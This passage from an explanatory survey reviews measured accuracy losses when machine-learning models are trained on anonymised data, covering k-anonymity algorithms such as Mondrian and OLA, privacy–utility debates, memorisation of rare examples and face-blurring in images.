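Chen and colleagues' results suggest that whether anonymising the input helps also depends on how heavily the data is altered. Using a model trained on raw images, they searched anonymised databases with raw pictures and with anonymised ones. When faces in the database were masked, masking the search picture as well raised the score from 31.0 to 35.8. When they were pixelated, which keeps more detail, pixelating the search picture lowered the score from 73.2 to 67.6. They recommend keeping the original model where possible and altering as little of each image as the law allows, but this advice is useful only to organisations that were allowed to train on raw data.

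An organisation needs some raw test data to find out which option is better for a particular model, but it may not be allowed to hold any. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by collecting a second test set of 500 portraits, either of celebrities or of people whose faces could not be identified. They also suggest using the score on blurred portraits as a rough guide to the score on raw ones. The two scores are close for most of their models, but they differ by 12 points for LF.

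## Measured losses on tables of personal records

Most measurements of the accuracy loss on tables come from a handful of public datasets. The most popular is Adult, an extract from the 1994 US census with records of about 45,000 people. Models use attributes such as age, education, occupation and marital status to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. k-anonymising Adult often lowers a model's accuracy by a few percentage points or not at all. On other tables, the same algorithms can remove most of a model's advantage over guessing.

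### How Mondrian forms groups

Many of these studies use Mondrian, an algorithm that LeFevre and colleagues published in 2006. It starts with the whole table as a single group and repeatedly splits groups in two. For each split, it picks the quasi-identifier whose values cover the widest range relative to the whole column and splits the group at the median. It stops splitting a group when another split would leave fewer than k records on one side. Each final group gets one band per quasi-identifier, just wide enough to cover its members. For categories such as occupation, the algorithm either puts the values in a fixed order and treats them like numbers, or follows a hierarchy of broader categories.

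Suppose Mondrian is applied to the clinic's six patients with k = 2. Age and postcode both cover their full range at the start, so it could cut by either; suppose it cuts by age. The median lies between Carla, who is 52, and David, who is 55, so Anna, Ben and Carla form one group and David, Elif and Farid the other. Neither group can be cut again because three records cannot make two groups of two. A model that gives each group its most common diagnosis is right about four of the six patients. The first grouping in the clinic's table, which put only Anna and Ben together, allows five correct answers. Mondrian did not produce that grouping because it places its cuts without using the diagnosis.

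### Four algorithms on four tables

In 2021, Slijepčević and colleagues compared Mondrian with three other general-purpose algorithms. Optimal Lattice Anonymization (OLA) is a global method. It searches all combinations of coarsening levels for the columns to find those that make the table k-anonymous after suppressing a few records (up to 3% in the main runs), then picks the one with the best information-loss score. The other two are local. Top-down greedy anonymisation splits the table around pairs of very dissimilar records, and a clustering method takes a random record and groups it with its k−1 nearest neighbours.

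Slijepčević and colleagues trained four conventional classifiers on the results: a linear support vector machine, which separates the classes with a flat boundary; k-nearest neighbours, which gives a new record the majority label of the ten most similar training records; and random forests and XGBoost, which each combine many decision trees. They left out deep networks because they wanted models that are at least partly transparent. All the tests were matched, and the scores in the table are F1, so the percentages are losses of F1 rather than accuracy.

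| Dataset | Records | Quasi-identifiers | What the model predicts | Mondrian | OLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 45,222 | 8 | Income above $50,000 | Slight decline up to k = 100 | Erratic, with a large drop between k = 61 and k = 85, depending on the classifier |
| California housing | 20,640 | 5 | Position relative to the ocean | Moderate decline, then a drop of up to 17% at k = 79 | Large drop at k = 6 or k = 12 |
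| Contraceptive choice | 1,473 | 3 | No, short-term or long-term method | Decline | Similar decline, slightly worse at low k |
| Mammography | 830 | 5 | Benign or malignant lesion | Moderate decline, then a severe drop at k = 59 | Drop of 18–47% between k = 8 and k = 26 |

The two local methods behaved much like Mondrian on Adult, where their scores barely fell. Elsewhere they were more erratic.

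The contrast between Adult and the mammography data is partly due to size. A table of 830 records can have at most 14 groups at k = 59, while Adult can have 452 even at k = 100. Limiting Adult to 14 groups would require a k of about 3,200. The same k therefore alters a small table much more than a large one, and a loss measured on Adult is a poor guide to what a clinic with a few hundred patients should expect.

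The accuracy loss also depends on how strongly the quasi-identifiers predict the target. In the housing data, the model has to predict a district's position relative to the ocean, and two of the five quasi-identifiers are longitude and latitude. Coarsening them removes most of the information that determines the answer. The tree-based classifiers performed best with these coarse coordinates, while the support vector machine failed completely on the anonymised housing data.

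Slijepčević and colleagues note that k = 100 is far above the values that organisations use in practice. Mondrian's steep drops, at k = 59 and k = 79, therefore matter less than OLA's, some of which come at k = 6 or k = 12.

### Why scores suddenly drop

The largest drop on Adult came at k = 85, when OLA erased marital status by replacing every value with a single category. A random forest's score had held steady from k = 62 to k = 84, even as OLA suppressed more and more records, but it collapsed at k = 85. XGBoost's score fell to the zero-rule baseline at the same point. Being married was the attribute most strongly correlated with a high income (0.45 on a scale from −1 to 1). Erasing education, which OLA did at k = 20, 39 and 61, caused smaller but noticeable drops.

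A global method is prone to such drops because a change of level affects every record. OLA also selects columns using an information-loss score that does not account for the label, so it may generalise the best predictor rather than a useless one. Allowing suppression made the individual drops smaller on average, because OLA could delete a few unusual records and keep a finer level for the rest, but it also made the scores fluctuate more.

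Local methods can fail in a similar way. When k rose from 78 to 79 on the housing data, Mondrian removed all remaining detail about latitude from every group. The number of groups fell from 143 to 85, and many of the remaining groups mixed records with different target values. On the mammography data, scores fell between k = 58 and k = 59 even though the number of groups rose from five to seven. Mondrian had kept more detail about the patient's age but erased the shape of the lesion. By k = 72 only two groups were left, which mainly lowered the nearest-neighbour classifier's scores.

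The two remaining algorithms have a different weakness, which is that their scores jump up and down between neighbouring values of k. When k rises by one, the first group takes in an extra record, which shifts the starting point of every later group and can change the grouping of the whole table. Fixing the random choices did not help. Anyone who uses these algorithms should compare several values of k, because a good or bad result at a single value may be luck.

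### Losses caused by data preparation

Some measured losses come mainly from how the data is encoded rather than from the information that anonymisation removes. In their first runs, Slijepčević and colleagues got poor scores at low k and better ones at high k, as if stronger anonymisation made the models more accurate. The cause was a mistake in how they encoded age bands and other numerical ranges for the classifiers. Their software stored a band such as 1–5 as text and gave each distinct band its own on/off input. Coarsening even one record turned a whole column of numbers into text.

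At low k there were many bands, each shared by few people, and the classifiers could no longer use the fact that 34 is close to 35. At higher k the bands merged, leaving fewer inputs, which made the task easier again. Replacing each band with its average solved the problem. An earlier study had found much larger losses with Mondrian on Adult, and Slijepčević and colleagues suspect that differences in data preparation may explain the discrepancy.

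Their test of microaggregation, which replaces the values in each group with the group's average, also conflicted with earlier work. They used a public software library on six columns of Adult, and accuracy fell from 84.3% on raw data to nearly the zero-rule baseline over the first 20 values of k. In an earlier study that used the same columns and a related method, accuracy declined only gradually from 84.6%. Mondrian lost almost no accuracy on these columns. The earlier study's software and some of its settings are unpublished, so the reason for the difference remains unclear. A loss measured with one program may not apply to another that enforces the same k.

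### Anonymising around a trained model

Goldsteen and colleagues trained neural networks. Their four-step method, accuracy-guided anonymisation, replaces Mondrian's median cuts with cuts that preserve a particular model's predictions.

1. Train the model on the raw data and record its prediction for each training record.
2. Train a decision tree to reproduce these predictions, with the restriction that each leaf, or end point of the tree, must contain at least k records.
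3. Treat each leaf as a group. Among the records with the group's most common label, find the one closest to the group's median, and give its quasi-identifier values to everyone in the group.
4. Retrain the model on the anonymised records.

For the clinic's patients, a tree trained to separate asthma from diabetes could make its first cut between the ages of 38 and 52. The model would then be right about five of the six patients instead of four. An organisation that outsources the training can use a small stand-in model for the first step, or skip that step and use the true labels.

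The method gave more accurate models than Mondrian and two other general-purpose algorithms in every run that Goldsteen and colleagues report, with k up to 1,000. An older method by LeFevre and colleagues, which builds the tree from the true labels, did about as well for simple models and slightly worse for neural networks. In these comparisons, the researchers trained the tree on 40% of the data and anonymised a different 40%. A leaf that held k records in the first part may have held fewer in the second, so some groups may have been slightly smaller than the stated k.

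The next table shows accuracy on raw test data from Adult, with 12 quasi-identifiers, and Loan, a set of 421,095 loans from the online lender Lending Club. Loan has 43 attributes, 18 of which were treated as quasi-identifiers.

| Dataset and model | Trained on raw data | Trained on anonymised data | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, random forest | 83% | 83% at k = 50; 81% at k = 100 | 0; 2 |
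| Adult, neural network | 89% | 82% at k = 25; 81% at k = 50 | 7; 8 |
| Loan, random forest | 92% | 92% at k = 100 | 0 |
| Loan, neural network | 95% | 92% at k = 200 | 3 |

On Adult, the network trained on raw data was 13 points more accurate than the zero-rule baseline of about 76%. At k = 50, it lost eight of those points, more than half its lead.

It is less clear that the network's larger loss was due to the type of model. The two models had almost the same accuracy after anonymisation, so the difference in their losses comes from their accuracy on raw data, which varies a lot within the study. In another of its experiments on Adult, a random forest reached 90% with raw data and a smaller network 86.5%. The figures also have no margins of error. The result on Loan is more clearly encouraging, because a loss of three points or less at k = 100 or 200 is small for 18 quasi-identifiers.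 However, the other 25 attributes stayed exact, and the models could still rely on them. The method failed on the 600 products of Purchase100.

Another study with a neural network found almost no loss on Adult. De Reus, Oprescu and van Elsen (2023), in *Energy cost and machine learning accuracy impact of k-anonymisation and synthetic data*, used the anonymisation program ARX to coarsen and suppress values. Their network scored 84.6% with raw training data, 84.7% at k = 3, 84.2% at k = 10 and 83.7% at k = 27, although ARX had suppressed 19–32% of all cells. Training on synthetic data gave 82.8%. Logistic regression lost just as little from k-anonymity, and the nearest-neighbour classifier gained about a percentage point.

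The results on their second dataset, of 649 school pupils, are not good evidence that anonymisation improves a model, although accuracy rose substantially. The task was to predict on which side of a cut-off a pupil's mark fell. The network's accuracy rose from 70.6% to 86.1% with k-anonymity at k = 3, with 74% of the cells suppressed, and to 75.5% with synthetic data. De Reus and colleagues suspect that anonymisation had in effect preselected the data. At k = 10, all three classifiers scored exactly 82.6%, as they would if each gave every pupil the same answer. De Reus and colleagues do not report a zero-rule baseline to check this against, or specify whether the test data was anonymised.

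More recent work deals with tables that are only partly coarse, because some people share exact values and others do not. *Learning from Anonymized and Incomplete Tabular Data*, the 2026 study that recovered much of the lost accuracy through better data preparation, simulates such tables by coarsening or deleting the values in a third, two thirds or all of the original columns. It does this in the training data, the test data or both. For each method, it measures how much of the raw-data score the model retains. The score gives every class equal weight, so a model cannot do well by always choosing the most common answer.

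### Is the loss worth it?

A small accuracy loss is only worthwhile if anonymisation provides real protection. Goldsteen and colleagues tested this with a membership inference attack, an attempt to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. The attack was right 67% of the time against the random forest trained on raw Loan data, and 51% of the time when the data was anonymised at k = 100, where random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

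k-anonymity is much weaker against attackers who already know that someone is in the table and want to learn a sensitive attribute, such as Anna's diagnosis in the clinic's table. Brickell and Shmatikov (2008), in *The Cost of Privacy*, argued that coarsening was hardly ever worth it for this purpose. They compared k-anonymity with a much simpler remedy, which is to delete either all the quasi-identifiers or the sensitive attribute. An attacker who knows only people's quasi-identifiers then learns nothing about any individual. Publishing coarse quasi-identifiers next to the sensitive attribute makes sense only if researchers gain something from having both.

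In one experiment on the Adult dataset, the quasi-identifiers were age, sex and race, and the sensitive attribute was occupation. An attacker without access to the quasi-identifiers could guess a person's occupation correctly 13.3% of the time by always naming the most common one. An attacker with the raw table could guess correctly 23.7% of the time. k-anonymity reduced this only to 22.4% at k = 100 and 22.2% at k = 1,000.

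In this set-up, few people stood out in the raw table, so k-anonymity required little change to the data. Adult has 74 different ages, two sexes and five categories of race, which makes at most 740 combinations, with an average of at least 61 people in each. But the experiment shows that a large group offers little protection if its members tend to have the same occupation.

Stricter rules address this weakness. l-diversity requires each group to contain at least l well-represented values of the sensitive attribute, and t-closeness requires the mix of values in each group to be close to the mix in the whole table. *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?* (2025) lists both, along with k-anonymity, as the main anonymisation methods in use. Brickell and Shmatikov object that l-diversity can accept a group that reveals a great deal about its members and reject one that reveals nothing.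 If 1% of a population has a rare cancer, a group in which 30% have it may count as diverse, while a group in which 1% have it may fail the test. In their experiment, l-diversity cut the attacker's success to 17.3% at l = 10. At l = 15 the attacker learned nothing, but only because the algorithm had erased the quasi-identifiers.

The coarse columns did not help researchers predict marital status in this experiment. Classifiers trained on the anonymised versions scored below the 69.3% achieved by one trained on exact data without the occupation column. Brickell and Shmatikov concluded that even a small gain in privacy makes a table almost useless for tasks of this kind. They could construct an artificial table in which suppressing one column gave full privacy without making the data less useful to the researcher, but they doubted that real data often looks like that.

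Li and Li (2009), in *On the Tradeoff Between Privacy and Utility in Data Publishing*, replied that this conclusion followed from the way the comparison was set up and could be reached without an experiment. If the researcher and the attacker both want to predict the sensitive attribute and know the same things, they learn the same amount from the anonymised table, so any gain for research is an equal loss of privacy. Brickell and Shmatikov avoided this tie by giving the researcher extra columns that the attacker did not know. The researcher can use those columns to predict the sensitive attribute fairly well even after all the quasi-identifiers are removed, and so has little left to gain, while the attacker starts with almost nothing and has more to gain.

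Li and Li consider it wrong to put privacy and usefulness on the same scale. If data reveals that half the people near a small town get cancer, it may harm residents who apply for insurance, but it could also help people find a polluted site. If it reveals that one of two people in a group has cancer, it harms both people, and researchers learn nothing from it. Li and Li therefore measure privacy by the worst-affected person and usefulness by what the data shows about large populations. They measure usefulness as a loss compared with the raw data, as studies of accuracy loss do, rather than as a gain over a table with deleted columns.

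Their argument about shared targets applies most directly when the researcher predicts the sensitive attribute itself. Brickell and Shmatikov also ran tests in which the researcher predicted something else, such as marital status in the example above. The problem with these tests is that an anonymised table could have improved accuracy only slightly, so they cannot show that anonymisation destroys usefulness in general. With every column intact, the best classifier predicted marital status with 69.5% accuracy, so an anonymised table could have added at most 0.2 points to the 69.3%. In their other test of this kind, which predicted income, the corresponding figures were about 82.8% for a decision tree with all columns and 80.7% without the sensitive one.

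Li and Li, however, do not measure classification accuracy, because they accept that preventing attackers from learning a sensitive attribute also limits how well a classifier can predict it. They test how accurately the anonymised data reproduces statistics about large groups, such as the mix of occupations among men over 40. Good results on this test do not imply that a neural network trained on k-anonymised data will be accurate.

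For someone training a model, the dispute matters most when the label is itself the private fact, as in the earlier example of night work. Accuracy-guided anonymisation then helps the attacker too, because it is designed to form groups whose members get the same prediction.

Deleting columns is still a useful comparison, whichever label the model predicts. Brickell and Shmatikov found that removing age, sex and race from the Adult dataset lowered a decision tree's accuracy on income by 0.4 points, from 82.8% to 82.4%. When the tree predicted marital status, the same deletion lowered accuracy by 10.8 points. An organisation can run this test before it coarsens anything, and if the model does nearly as well without the quasi-identifiers, there is little reason to keep them in any form.

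### Hiding names from a language model

Conventional classifiers don't use the meanings of column names or values in a table. If someone renames "occupation" to "column 7" and "nurse" to "value 3", a decision tree makes the same predictions. One-to-one renaming also leaves the best achievable accuracy unchanged. People now also use language models to analyse tables. These models can draw on outside knowledge, so they may lose accuracy when the names are removed.

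Kumar, Cohen and Cohen tested this in October 2026 in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*. In their system, a language model reads a sample of labelled records and writes a short rule as program code. The system checks the rule against the training data, gives more weight to the records that the rules so far get wrong, and prompts the model for another rule. The finished classifier consists only of these rules. The main experiments used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model.

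The researchers replaced the names of the datasets, columns, classes and categories with arbitrary identifiers in eight tables. These included Adult, a table of criminal defendants, a table of stroke patients and one about drinking water. With 250 training records, the average error rose by 1.1 points (standard error 0.2), from 22.7% to 23.8%.

This loss is small, but it was enough to cancel the benefit of using a language model. SLIPPER, a conventional rule-learning program, had an average error of 23.1% on the same eight tables with the same number of records. Kumar and colleagues tested only renaming. They merged no categories and kept all numbers exact, so the tables were no closer to k-anonymity than before, and coarsening would add to the loss. The loss from renaming may shrink with more training data, since a model trained on thousands of records depends less on the meaning of each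 column.

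## Why deep networks are expected to lose more, and whether they do

Deep networks are usually expected to lose more accuracy than simpler models when trained on anonymised data. They rely on fine detail, keep improving with more records, and can learn a rare kind of case from a single example. Anonymisation removes detail, records and rare cases. But these reasons apply to any flexible model, however many layers it has. The few studies that train deep and simple models on the same anonymised data do not settle whether depth itself increases the loss.

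### Features built from fine detail

A feature is a quantity that a model calculates from the raw attributes and uses to make predictions. For a simple model such as logistic regression, an analyst usually chooses the features, such as a ten-year age band or the number of previous hospital stays. A deep network learns its own features during training. In a network that classifies photographs, the first layers typically respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers combine these into textures, parts of objects and whole objects. If the analyst would have grouped ages into ten-year bands anyway, replacing exact ages with those bands does not affect the logistic regression, but it removes detail that a deep network might have used.

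Suppose a disease affects 80% of men under 50 and of women aged 50 or over, but only 20% of everyone else, and the four groups are the same size. Logistic regression adds up separate effects for age and sex, and neither predicts the disease on its own, so its accuracy is 50%. A network can combine the two attributes into one feature and reach 80%, the highest accuracy possible. If the data holder then generalises every age to 0–99, only sex is left to predict from and every model scores 50%, so the network loses 30 points and logistic regression loses none.

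Both models end up with the same score, and the network lost more only because it started higher. Its larger drop therefore doesn't make logistic regression the better choice.

The example also applies to other kinds of model. A decision tree can reach 80% by splitting on sex and then on age, and so can logistic regression if the analyst adds a column that marks younger men and older women. On tables, random forests and boosted trees use exact values as readily as networks do, so there is little reason to expect networks to lose more accuracy. The argument is more convincing for photographs and sound recordings, where the useful features combine thousands of pixels or sound samples, and hand-designed features have long given less accurate results than learned ones.

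### Fewer records

Suppression leaves fewer records to learn from. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, measured how error depends on the amount of training data. They trained networks on subsets of several large datasets, each subset about twice the size of the one before. Error fell roughly as a power of the number of records:

error ≈ α × m^(−β)

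Here m is the number of training records, α is a constant for the task, and β is an exponent that sets how quickly the error falls as m grows. Keeping a share r of the records multiplies the error by r^(−β). The table applies this formula to the exponents Hestness and colleagues measured, assuming the data holder suppresses records at random. Cross-entropy is a penalty that grows as the model gives the right answer a lower probability.

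| Task and measure of error | Exponent β | Rise in error if 10% of records go | Rise in error if half go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word, cross-entropy | 0.066 | 0.7% | 5% |
| German–English translation, share of wrong words or word parts | 0.128 | 1.4% | 9% |
| Speech recognition, share of wrong characters | 0.299 | 3.2% | 23% |
| ImageNet photographs, share classified wrongly | 0.309 | 3.3% | 24% |
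| ImageNet photographs, cross-entropy | 0.35 | 3.8% | 27% |

Earlier theory had mostly predicted an exponent of 0.5 or 1, which means losing half the records would raise the error by 41% or 100%. Real networks were less sensitive to lost records than that.

The rises in the table are relative, and strictly they apply only to the reducible error, the part that more data could remove. If a network gets 20% of cases wrong and the ideal predictor would get 5% wrong, the reducible error is 15 percentage points. Suppressing half the records would then add 0.7 points if the exponent is 0.07, and 4.1 points if it is 0.35. Data holders usually suppress far less than half. Slijepčević and colleagues let one algorithm delete up to 3% of records, which would raise an error of 20% to about 20.2% at the ImageNet exponent.

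The formula fails for very small datasets. With fewer than about 25 images per category, the ImageNet networks were roughly as inaccurate as random guessing. If a dataset is only slightly above such a threshold, suppressing a modest share of its records could eliminate most of a network's accuracy.

Later studies of images and text confirmed that error follows a power law, according to *A Probabilistic Method to Predict Classifier Accuracy on Larger Datasets* (2023). But the exponents in the table come from 2017 networks. Newer designs have replaced most of those used for text and speech, so the exponents are only a rough guide to current models.

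A simpler model loses less from suppression if it had already stopped benefiting from more data. In the speech tests, a network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours. A network with 87 million parameters kept improving well beyond that. Cutting an archive from 1,000 hours to 500 would hardly affect the smallest network but would raise the largest network's error by about 23%, though the largest would probably still make fewer mistakes.

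But among networks that are large enough for their data, the same results suggest that the most accurate network loses the fewest percentage points of accuracy when records are removed. Hestness and colleagues found that a better design lowered the error at every dataset size without changing the exponent, so losing half the records would multiply every network's error by the same factor. At the ImageNet exponent, an error of 20% would rise to 24.8%, and an error of 30% to 37.2%.

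All these calculations assume that the suppressed records are a random sample. But anonymisation mainly suppresses the records of unusual people, and losing those can reduce a model's accuracy more than losing the same number of randomly chosen records.

### Cases that occur only once

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) explains why single unusual examples matter. Feldman treats each category in a dataset as a mixture of many types, most of them rare. Pictures of birds, for example, show many species from many angles and in many settings. A few of these combinations are common, but many others appear only once or twice. Feldman assumes that a model cannot reliably classify a type until it has been trained on an example of it.

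Suppose a type appears exactly once among n training examples. It may be so rare that the model will almost never encounter it again, or it may make up about one in n future cases, and a single example isn't enough to tell which. To get the more common types right, the model has to learn the label of every such example, including those from types it will almost never see again. In a long-tailed dataset, types with a frequency of around one in n together make up a substantial share of future cases, so ignoring them would hurt accuracy.

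Feldman calls this memorisation and defines its amount for an example as

P(correct on the example | trained with it) − P(correct on the example | trained without it)

A score near 1 means the model gets the example right only because that example was in the training data. The model needs only to connect the example's label with similar cases, not to store the whole example.

He proves that each example of this kind that a model fails to fit adds at least τ to its expected error, where τ is the expected frequency of a type that has appeared once. He illustrates this with 50,000 types, n = 50,000 training examples and ten possible labels. The types' frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the second most common type is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are then the only ones of their type, and τ is 0.47/n. A model that guesses the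 labels for these types is wrong nine times out of ten, so its error rises by about 0.17 × 0.47 × 0.9, or 7 percentage points. Even the best possible learner would have an error of 15%, because many types never appear in the training data.

k-anonymity is designed to ensure that no record stands alone, so it tends to merge or delete exactly such examples. Farid, the clinic's only patient over 58, is one of them. Higher values of k also affect types with several examples. In Feldman's illustration, 17% of records belong to types with one member, 32% to types with fewer than five and 40% to types with fewer than ten.

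However, rare types and altered records do not overlap completely. A patient may be unusual because of a laboratory value that k-anonymity leaves unchanged, so a model can still learn from the record. Another patient may have a unique combination of age and postcode but a typical illness, and coarsening that record may not reduce accuracy.

### How much single examples matter in practice

In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the theory on photographs. They trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of a dataset, and scored how far each example was memorised by comparing networks that had seen it with those that had not. On ImageNet, about 32% of training examples had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing all of them lowered accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number of random examples lowered it by 2.6. The difference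 is modest, partly because the memorised examples included mislabelled pictures and outliers that are of little use to a model.

They found a much larger effect when they looked for pairs in which one memorised training image strongly affected the result on one test image. In CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 categories, they found 1,015 such pairs, involving 888 of the 10,000 test images. Removing the training images in these pairs, at most 2% of the training set, lowered overall accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5% and accuracy on the 888 affected test images from 72.1% to 45.4%. If error follows the power law with the ImageNet exponent, removing a random 2% would have lowered overall accuracy by less than 0.2 points.

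This is close to a worst case, because Feldman and Zhang chose the training images for their effect on the test images. The strongest effects also came almost entirely from near-duplicates and photographs from the same series, which are artefacts of data collection. Such pairs made up fewer than a fifth of the total, though, and most of the others were merely images that looked very similar.

Multiplying the share of test cases affected by the drop in accuracy on them gives the overall loss for other datasets. Suppose 10% of test cases belong to types that occur once in the training data, and a model gets 80% of them right if it has memorised the matching training example and 30% if it has not. If anonymisation merges or deletes all these examples, overall accuracy falls by 0.10 × (80 − 30), or 5 points. For CIFAR-100, the same calculation gives 0.089 × 26.8, or 2.4 points, which is nearly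 all of the measured drop.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, cites studies of images and text that support the theory, but considers it unclear whether the theoretical results carry over to more typical datasets. It adds that memorising can harm a model if many labels are wrong. But Feldman's calculation may miss part of the benefit of memorising. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that a model that has memorised rare features separately can also handle new combinations of them. If so, removing one rare example could also affect other types of cases.

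Other models memorise too. Feldman points out that random forests and AdaBoost, which both combine many simple classifiers, reach their best accuracy on many tasks while fitting the training data perfectly. A nearest-neighbour classifier that copies the label of the single most similar record memorises by design. Logistic regression with a handful of attributes cannot fit individual records in this way. It has less accuracy to lose when those records are removed, because it already gets many of the rare cases wrong.

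### Minority groups lose more

Accuracy can fall by much more than the 5-point average for some people. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of a clinic's patients, and 40% of the minority's cases belong to types seen once, compared with 6.7% of the majority's. Rare types still account for 10% of all cases, so the overall loss is still 5 points, as in the example above. But accuracy falls by 20 points for the minority and 3.3 points for the majority.

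Minorities are likely to have more rare types because fewer records cover the same variety of cases. Feldman compares two subgroups that each contain 5,000 types, one with 50,000 training examples and the other with 10,000. If a learning method keeps every memorisation score at or below 0.5, the error rises by about 1.5 points for the larger subgroup and 3.5 points for the smaller one. The lowest error any learner could achieve is also higher for the smaller subgroup, at 11.3% compared with 1.8%. Greater variety has a similar effect. With the same limit on memorisation, the error rises by about 3.1 points for a subgroup with 50,000 examples but 25,000 types.

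These calculations concern limits on memorising in general, such as differential privacy. Feldman and Zhang also expect such limits to harm under-represented groups most. k-anonymity probably adds to the imbalance, because people in small groups more often have unusual combinations of quasi-identifiers, so the data holder has to coarsen or delete more of their records.

Street scenes provide some evidence of a similar effect for rare object categories. *LDFA* (2023) trained networks to label the pixels of anonymised street photographs and tested them on unaltered ones. Performance dropped more for riders, such as cyclists, than for more common categories, and the paper concludes that the choice of anonymisation method matters more for under-represented categories and smaller datasets. To find out whether anonymisation harms a minority, an organisation has to score its model separately for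 that minority, using unaltered test data.

### Deep and simple models on the same tables

Few studies train deep and simple models on the same anonymised data. Analysts mostly use conventional models for tables and deep networks for images, so a study of either kind of data often tests only one kind of model.

Wimmer and Powell (2014), in *A Comparison of the Effects of K-Anonymity on Machine Learning Algorithms*, tested six models on three tables before and after anonymising them at k = 2. The models were a small neural network, logistic regression, naive Bayes and three kinds of decision tree. They concluded that C4.5, one of the decision trees, handled anonymisation best, followed by naive Bayes and logistic regression. They found the neural network and the other two trees "problematic" and advised extra caution with them.

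Their own figures give little support to this ranking. On the largest table, with about 300,000 census records, C4.5 and CART, one of the "problematic" trees, both lost about 0.7 points. CART ranked lower because Wimmer and Powell were suspicious of a sharp rise in its accuracy on a table of cancer patients, and because it could not classify anything on a table of only five records. Logistic regression came third, although after anonymisation it correctly identified 95% fewer positive cases in the census data.

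The evidence that anonymisation hurt the neural network is even weaker. On the raw cancer data, the network labelled every patient positive and was wrong 34.5% of the time, so it had learned nothing that anonymisation could remove. For the census data, the paper reports both that the network improved and that it got slightly worse. A small network that fails on raw data is also a poor proxy for a modern deep network.

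Two later comparisons on the Adult census data found different results. In 2020, Goldsteen and colleagues' neural network lost several more points of accuracy than their random forest, but in 2023 de Reus and colleagues found that a network and logistic regression lost equally little. Neither comparison separates the effect of depth from the effect of starting with higher accuracy. A better test would compare a simple and a deep model that are equally accurate on raw data, and repeat the training enough times to tell a real difference from chance.

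### Do larger vision networks cope better?

*Impacts of Data Anonymization on Semantic Segmentation* (Zhou and Beyerer, 2022) tested several networks that assign each pixel of a street scene to a category such as road or person, and found that anonymising the images had statistically significant effects. According to Chen and colleagues' summary of the results, smaller networks and networks given higher-resolution images were more sensitive to anonymisation. The effect of resolution fits the argument about fine detail, since a sharper image gives a network more facial detail to lose. The effect of size contradicts the idea that more powerful networks lose more accuracy.

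Other studies conflict on the effect of network size. Chen and colleagues report that Lee and colleagues also found larger networks more robust in 2024, using COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. In 2023, Hukkelås and Lindseth found the opposite on COCO, where a deeper version of a network was more sensitive than a shallower one. Chen and colleagues suggest that the effect of size depends on the dataset, but that cannot be the whole explanation because both of these studies used COCO. Differences in the networks, the tasks or the anonymisation may also play a part.

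Network design also seems to matter, but again not consistently. Lee and colleagues found that anonymised training data harmed convolutional networks, which build up an image from small neighbourhoods of pixels, less than vision transformers of similar size, which relate distant patches of the image. In *LDFA*, blurring harmed Mask2Former, a network with transformer layers, more than the convolutional network PSPNet, but cutting out faces harmed PSPNet more. The PSPNet scores came from Zhou and Beyerer's earlier study, so some of the difference may come from how each team trained its networks.

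The choice of network makes little difference when faces are only a minor part of the task. Yang and colleagues trained 15 networks on ImageNet pictures with blurred faces. On raw images, these networks lost between 0.25 and 1.04 points of top-five accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right category is among the network's five best guesses.

### Pretraining and redundant data

Developers usually start with a vision or language network already trained on another large dataset and adapt it to their own data. If that first dataset was raw, the network already has detailed features and only has to learn from the anonymised data how to use them. The traffic detectors in *R-LiViT* probably benefited from this.

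One of Feldman and Zhang's experiments indicates how large this benefit could be. A network trained on all of CIFAR-100 was 75.9% accurate, while networks trained from scratch on a random 70% of the images averaged 72.3%. Feldman and Zhang then kept the features of the fully trained network fixed and trained only a new last layer on 70% of the images. Accuracy was 75.8%, so removing 30% of the data lowered accuracy by 0.1 points instead of 3.6. The number of training examples with a memorisation score above 0.25 also fell, from 18,099 to 38, which suggests that most memorising happens while a network builds its features. This is the most favourable case for pretraining, because the fixed features came from all the images, including the 30% withheld from the new layer.

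Large raw datasets also contain a lot of repetition. Feldman and Zhang think that most randomly chosen ImageNet examples are easy and add nothing that other examples do not already provide. Single images can be just as redundant. In *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) deleted more than 97% of the pixels in each training picture and trained networks to recognise the people shown. Accuracy fell from 95.8% to 91.0% for a 152-layer network and from 95.0% to 89.2% for an 18-layer network. The deeper network lost one percentage point less, even though its training pictures had slightly fewer pixels left.

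A network can evidently do without most of the detail in a picture if the right detail remains. Torp and colleagues gave networks the task of identifying people and used a statistical method to choose which pixels to keep, aiming to preserve accuracy. Anonymisation instead removes the pixels that identify people, whether or not a model needs them for its task.

Neither repetition across records nor pretraining helps much with rare cases. No other record repeats a type of case that occurs only once, and pretraining helps only if the earlier dataset contained similar examples. Pretraining on raw data also leaves the people in the earlier dataset without privacy protection.

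## Measured losses on images of people

Anonymising images of people reduces a model's accuracy only slightly when its task doesn't depend on the altered pixels. For example, blurring owners' faces in the training images of a network that identifies dog breeds lowers its accuracy by less than a percentage point. When the task is to find or describe people, the loss depends on how much of each person is altered, and blurring whole bodies can remove nearly all of a network's accuracy.

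### What each treatment does to the pixels

The common treatments all start with a mask, a map of the pixels to change. The software keeps every pixel outside the mask and writes new values inside it. If I is the image, R is the replacement, and M is 1 inside the mask and 0 outside, the new image is

I × (1 − M) + R × M

with the multiplication done pixel by pixel. The treatments differ in how they produce R. The table shows what happens to a row of six pixels that crosses a dark eye on light skin, with brightness running from 0 (black) to 255 (white).

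| Treatment | Brightness of the six pixels |
|---|---|
| None | 200, 200, 40, 40, 200, 200 |
| Blur (half of each pixel's own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's) | 200, 160, 80, 80, 160, 200 |
| Pixelation in blocks of three | 147, 147, 147, 147, 147, 147 |
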